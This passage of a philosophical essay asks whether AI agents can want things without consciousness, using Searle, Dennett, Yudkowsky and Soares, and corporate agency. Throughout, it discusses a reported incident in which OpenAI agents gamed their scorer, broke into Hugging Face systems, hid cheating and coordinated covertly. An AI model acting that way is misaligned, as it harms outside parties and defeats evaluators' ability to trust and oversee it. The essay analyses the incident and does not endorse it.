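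The choice of definition doesn't affect the answer as long as one uses the same definition throughout. Taking 1 from the broad definition and 0.2 from the narrow one is a mistake, because it gives 10 percent and doubles the estimated danger without any new evidence. On the broad definition, it is almost certain that AI has wants, since chess programs arguably had them decades ago, so the argument depends mostly on P(K | W).

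### "Between you and your dictionary"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI "wants" something, in their sense, if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings like ours. Such an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They say that whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win depends on how the reader defines the word.

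In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that behaviour resembling wanting should appear. A thermostat responds to one measurement in one way. A digger wasp does much more, but partly by following a recipe. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, and then pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she may drag it back and inspect again, over and over. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that wasps may be more flexible than this suggests, and that the ones that failed may have had a glitch in that one circumstance. Their main point is that recipes cover only the problems they were made for. Animals that face many kinds of problem do better if they can keep working towards a result when the recipe fails, so evolution keeps producing animals that behave as though they want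 things.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI tendencies that look like wanting from the outside. In their book's story about an AI called Sable, training on difficult problems gives it tendencies to seek knowledge, probe the limits of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. They explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* that Sable doesn't do this for the joy of knowledge.

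One can use the Stockfish example against them. Stockfish will do nothing to stop an opponent who tips over the board or walks off with its pieces. If it still wants to win, some wanting is harmless, and we learn little about the danger by showing that a system wants things. If it doesn't want to win, a system can plan very well without wanting anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the first half of this. They care about how much of the world a system can steer, and Stockfish steers only the pieces on its board. So the dictionary remark is fair about Stockfish, since both sides agree on how it picks its moves and what it will do if someone tips over the board. The remark is less fair as a general policy, because readers who hear that a machine wants something tend to expect it to have the other traits that accompany wanting in people.

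Some readers reject the argument at this step. The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), from Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The answer depends on whether such reasoning predicts the particular system's behavior well. It works for Stockfish playing chess but not for the CoinRun agent near a coin, so a general yes or no would be a mistake.

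### Would consciousness change the prediction?

*Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay published in The Hinternet, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of something like a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and falls back on a modest one when challenged. On this account, they claim that AI systems will develop malign intentions, then fall back on saying that it doesn't matter whether the systems have intentions, because they will behave as if they did. The essayist thinks that much of their book's argument makes sense only if the machines become conscious, and that whether an AI is conscious and whether it wants things affect what we should predict it will do.

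If two agents had the same internal processing but only one felt anything, they would still do the same things, and someone who knew every detail of that processing could predict both without knowing which one felt. But nobody knows a large AI system in that much detail, so anyone predicting its behavior has to rely on clues, and whether it is conscious might be a useful one.

In animals, feeling comes with recognisable behaviour. An animal in pain protects the injured part, learns to avoid the place where it was hurt, and will give up some food to get relief. If we learned that an AI agent could suffer, we might expect it to try to escape a long and hopeless task, even though nobody had given it that aim. We would be assuming that consciousness comes with the same behaviour in machines as in animals. That may be true, but we can't check it because we have no confirmed case of a conscious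 machine.

The essayist is therefore right that consciousness could bear on prediction, but this only weakly supports the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. Their argument requires a system that keeps steering towards an outcome when people get in the way. We can test this directly, for example by blocking the system's usual route. Goal-directed skill and feeling may also occur separately. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and warns that we assume it goes with consciousness because the two go together in us.

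The complaint about shifting claims still has some merit. "Malign" suggests hatred or cruelty, which a system that merely steers need not have. A writer who defines wanting as steering and then calls an AI malicious has brought back something the definition left out, as Midgley thought Dawkins did with selfishness.

### The thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that real wanting requires consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares a person who is thirsty after a day without water with a lawn that is "thirsty" after a dry week. The person's thirst has intentionality, which means that it is about something, in this case water. Searle calls this intentionality intrinsic because it doesn't depend on how anybody describes the person. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, because we describe it as though it wanted water although it wants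 nothing.

Searle thought that anyone who denied the distinction between real and as-if desires would end up attributing minds to everything, including water that "tries" to get to the bottom of a hill. Dennett, who denied that the line was sharp, would answer that the lawn fails his test because its supposed desire adds nothing to what a gardener already knows. But Searle wouldn't have been satisfied even if the lawn had passed, because he thought no amount of successful prediction could turn an as-if desire into a real one.

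Searle also argued that desire is connected to consciousness. We always want a thing under some description. A man who has never heard that water is H2O may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Searle held that neither the man's behaviour nor the state of his neurons can fully determine which of these he wants. If the desire is conscious, the way the thing appears to him determines it. Searle concluded that an unconscious state counts as a desire only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious, which he called the connection principle.

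Rajcic and Søgaard raised much the same difficulty about a mouse and its cheese. They concluded that no one can measure a goal objectively, whereas Searle thought consciousness supplied the missing fact.

The difficulty is real, but behaviour can show more about what someone wants than Searle allowed. A man who wants water may leave a bottle labelled "H2O" on the table if he doesn't know that H2O is water. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour gave similar evidence, which doesn't depend on assuming that they were conscious. "The flag" and "a flag obtained in a way the scorer will accept" often referred to the same piece of data, and many agents treated it as worth having only under the second description. This doesn't determine exactly what they wanted, but it isn't obvious that consciousness does that for people either, since someone can be fully aware of wanting a change without knowing which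 change she wants.

In 2014, Searle applied his view to AI in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill. But he thought it unrealistic to worry that computers would set out to destroy us on their own, because they have no beliefs, desires or motives.

Searle's prediction here doesn't follow from his claim about which motives are real, because as-if motives can be just as effective as real ones. The agents in July 2026 spent several days getting into a company that nobody had told them to enter, and they did so whether or not any of their aims were real. Their success is good evidence against using Searle's theory of mind as reassurance, though it isn't evidence against the theory itself.

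### Desires without awareness, and companies

Unconscious desires in people are a problem for anyone who ties wanting closely to consciousness. A man may find fault with each of his brother's successes, sincerely deny that he is jealous, and realise years later that he was. His desire to see his brother fail explains the criticism, even though he was unaware of that desire at the time.

Experimental evidence also comes from *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), in which Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had volunteers squeeze a handgrip to earn money. Before each squeeze, a screen showed the stake, either a pound coin or a penny. The volunteers squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture appeared too briefly for them to say which coin it was. But they knew all along that they were squeezing for money, so the experiment shows only that they were unaware of the cue, not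 that they were unaware of the desire.

Searle could fit both cases into his theory, since the brother's jealousy did eventually become conscious, and the volunteers could have seen the coin if it had stayed on the screen longer. His principle requires only that a desire could become conscious, which makes it hard to test. If a brain injury permanently prevented the brother from noticing his jealousy, it would go on spoiling family dinners as before. Searle could say that jealousy is still the kind of state that can be conscious in people, but then the explanation no longer depends on whether the brother's own jealousy can become conscious.

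Unconscious human desires show that a desire can operate without being conscious, but not that a being with no consciousness could have one. Companies are a better test. Hardly anyone thinks that a company feels anything, yet we readily say that one wants to enter the Chinese market.

Saying that a firm wants something isn't always shorthand for saying that its directors want it, as Christian List and Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a firm will move a factory abroad only if the move would save money and quality would hold up, and its three directors vote on these two points separately.

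| Director | Would it save money? | Would quality hold up? | Should the firm move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the directors accepts each point, so by the firm's own rule it moves, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. To predict what the firm will do next, such as selling the old building, we have to go by its decision and not by what most of its directors want.

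Searle would say that a company's aims still come from conscious people, because they cast the votes and write the rules. This is true, and it is a real difference between a company and an AI agent, but the difference is smaller than it looks because people also wrote the text that models learn from, designed their training and gave them tasks. In both cases, conscious people set up a process that can arrive at an aim none of them holds. Anyone who accepts that the company's aim properly explains the move needs a further reason to deny that the agents' aim explains the attack.

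### Whose goals are they?

Tom Cochrane, a philosopher who works on emotion, argues that an agent needs goals of its own and that these goals must be grounded in caring.

One way to make the case starts with instrumental goals. A clerk files a form because her manager wants it filed. She may not care about the form, but she cares about her wages because she has children to support. Each goal matters to her because of another, and the chain has to end in something she cares about for its own sake. For the Hugging Face agents, the chain goes from learning about the scorer to passing the test, and perhaps to helping other agents pass. If we ask why an agent should care whether it passes, we can only answer that training made it act that way. On Cochrane's view, the goal would then belong to whoever wanted the test done.

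Whether wanting requires consciousness depends on what it means to care about something. If caring about a child partly means feeling fear when she is late home, a machine without feelings can't care about anything. But caring can also mean giving something lasting importance. A parent notices threats to her child in a kitchen, a car park or a conversation about something else, and her concern doesn't fade when someone phrases a request differently. A machine could in principle have that kind of concern even if it felt nothing.

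Understood in this second way, Cochrane's condition is useful for prediction. Models tested with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product attacked outside systems far less, so whatever the agents wanted in July doesn't seem to have carried over to every setting where the model was used. Most models in the simulated world with scarce energy were also inconsistent about survival. These systems have aims within a task, but there is much less evidence that they care about anything across tasks.

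The condition seems too strict a requirement for having any motive at all. The bored clerk opens one drawer and not another because she wants to find the right one, even if that aim came from her manager. That explanation would still hold if she stopped caring about her wages but finished the afternoon's filing anyway.

### Four uses of motive talk

The disagreement looks different for each purpose.

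| Purpose | Consciousness is needed or relevant | Consciousness isn't needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | The Hinternet's essayist, who thinks it makes a difference | Gowers; Yudkowsky and Soares; Dennett |
| Explaining an act | Searle; Cochrane, if caring has to be felt | List |
| Blaming the system | Anyone who thinks blame requires a capacity for guilt or suffering | List and Pettit, who hold companies responsible |
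| Concern for its welfare | Anyone who thinks only felt experience can be good or bad for a being | Those who think a being fares well when it gets what it desires |

Blame includes several practices that usually occur together. We may threaten a wrongdoer to deter him, demand that he account for himself, or think he deserves to suffer. Deterrence requires only that a system represents the threat and prefers to avoid the threatened outcome. To give an account, a system must be able to recognise a reason against what it did and act on that reason next time. Deserved suffering makes no sense for something that can't suffer. So someone who says that a machine can't be blamed because it isn't conscious may be right about deserved suffering but wrong about deterrence.

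In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), Dennett argued that a person's promise is credible partly because she has something to lose by breaking it. By contrast, locking up an AI hardly inconveniences it, and dismantling it doesn't kill it if someone keeps a copy of the software. He recommended building something more like oracles, with no conscience and no fear of death, instead of conscious, humanlike agents. OpenAI shut down the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and nobody seems to have considered this a punishment.

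Gowers never meant the definition to support concern for a machine's welfare, and it would be a poor basis for it. If behaviour that fulfils aims were enough to justify such concern, we would have moral obligations to the chess engine Stockfish.

Even proof that an AI is conscious might change less than people expect. A writer in the Church Times describes a discussion in which everyone assumed that a machine's moral status would change if it became conscious. Presumably not all of them were vegans, which suggests that people can accept that animals are conscious and still eat them. This is a fair point about how people behave, though not about how they should. Gowers admits that he kept eating meat and never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that no one could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

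### What "rogue" leaves out

Headlines that call an AI agent "rogue" suggest that it was under control until it decided to leave, like an elephant that has left its herd or an officer who has stopped taking orders. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio objected that the word hides human decisions, as did articles in the Columbia Journalism Review and Techdirt.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI trained the model to be persistent, gave many of its agents tasks that turned out to be impossible, ran tens of thousands of them at once, and failed to isolate them. A reader who learns only that the agents went rogue won't ask who approved any of this. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains more broadly that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI might destroy humanity. A company may well benefit if people think its product is terrifyingly powerful, which is a reason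 to check its claims but doesn't show that they are false.

A related objection is that the will in such cases is always a person's. According to a writer in Communications of the ACM, our vocabulary is so poor that we describe programs in human terms, and then mistake the effects of an earlier act of will for the will itself. Programmers write functions named "Wants" and "Goal", for example. The computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked this habit in 1976, suggesting that a programmer who had named part of his program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he was still impressed.

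This is good advice about labels, and it applies to the agents. If we replace "wants to know how the scorer works" with "has state G0034", we still need to say that agents with this state look for information about the scorer, avoid their flags and try another method when one fails, and that describes an aim. It is also hard to find the earlier act of will that this behaviour was supposed to carry out. People at OpenAI wanted a persistent agent and a completed test, but none of them wanted a break-in at Hugging Face.

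Words for human traits can mislead when applied to AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that the most frightening part of the incident was "communication and selflessness among machines", and that it made him much more worried about humans losing a conflict with them. "Selflessness" suggests that an agent with good prospects would give them up for the group. But most of the agents that volunteered had little left to lose, and one that still had something to lose withdrew. Saying that agents helped one another when they had little to give up fits better and is less alarming.

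But refusing to mention aims can mislead people just as badly. A security manager who hears that the attack was only a software fault will probably close the gap that the agents used and expect the trouble to end. If she hears instead that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer and kept changing their methods, she will close the gap but also expect them to look for another, and will ask whether the test gives them a reason to. She can expect this without believing that they feel anything.

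Cheung makes a similar point by distinguishing two kinds of anthropomorphism. Weak anthropomorphism treats a system as humanlike to predict what it will do, while strong anthropomorphism takes it to be human in every respect. The strong kind can make people too relaxed as well as too frightened. No human would go to such lengths over a pointless test, so someone who pictures the agent as a human will assume the agent won't either.

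Even sceptics find such language hard to avoid. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering say they see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. They regard the agents' tactics as learned, and add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. But they also write that the agents communicated surreptitiously and covered up cheating. Covering something up means hiding it so that somebody won't find out, which is an aim. If by "volition" they mean conscious choice, they may be right, but they still attribute aims to the agents.

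### Can the machine have a motive and the company be responsible?

Ordinary cases suggest that attributing motives to the agents need not reduce OpenAI's responsibility, though much of the heat in this dispute comes from assuming that it does. Suppose a man trains a guard dog to chase strangers and leaves the gate open. The dog wants to catch the postman, which explains why it runs at him and ignores a passing cat. If the dog bites him, the owner is responsible, and the dog's desire makes the owner's carelessness worse because he knew about it when he left the gate open.

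The agents' aims explain where they went, while OpenAI's decisions explain why there were persistent agents with impossible tasks and a way out. Someone who knew only one of these explanations would have trouble preventing the same thing from happening again.

The assumption has some basis, though. When an adult freely and knowingly commits a crime, we often put less blame on people who made it easier. A householder who leaves a ladder in the garden is careless, but the burglar who climbs it gets most of the blame. If AI agents were like the burglar, a company could reasonably claim to be more like the householder, which may be what critics of the word "rogue" fear.

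An agent needs more than a motive to be blamed like the burglar, who can understand the law, answer for what he did and pay for the damage. A dog has motives but can do none of this, and a small child can do little of it. AI agents can write about rules, and a few of those in July raised ethical objections. But they own nothing, nobody can sue them, and OpenAI decided what to train them to do and where to run them. Even if an agent someday met every condition for blame, its developer could still be responsible, as an employer often is for damage an employee does at work.

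Denying the motive also doesn't reliably keep attention on the company. Calling the behavior a "glitch" can hide as many decisions as calling it "rogue", because it suggests nobody could have foreseen the trouble. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge AI programs by objective standards avoids this problem by holding a company responsible for the risks it took, however we describe its software's state of mind. A newspaper could do something similar with the headline "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how they would be marked", which gives the agents' motive and identifies whose agents they were.
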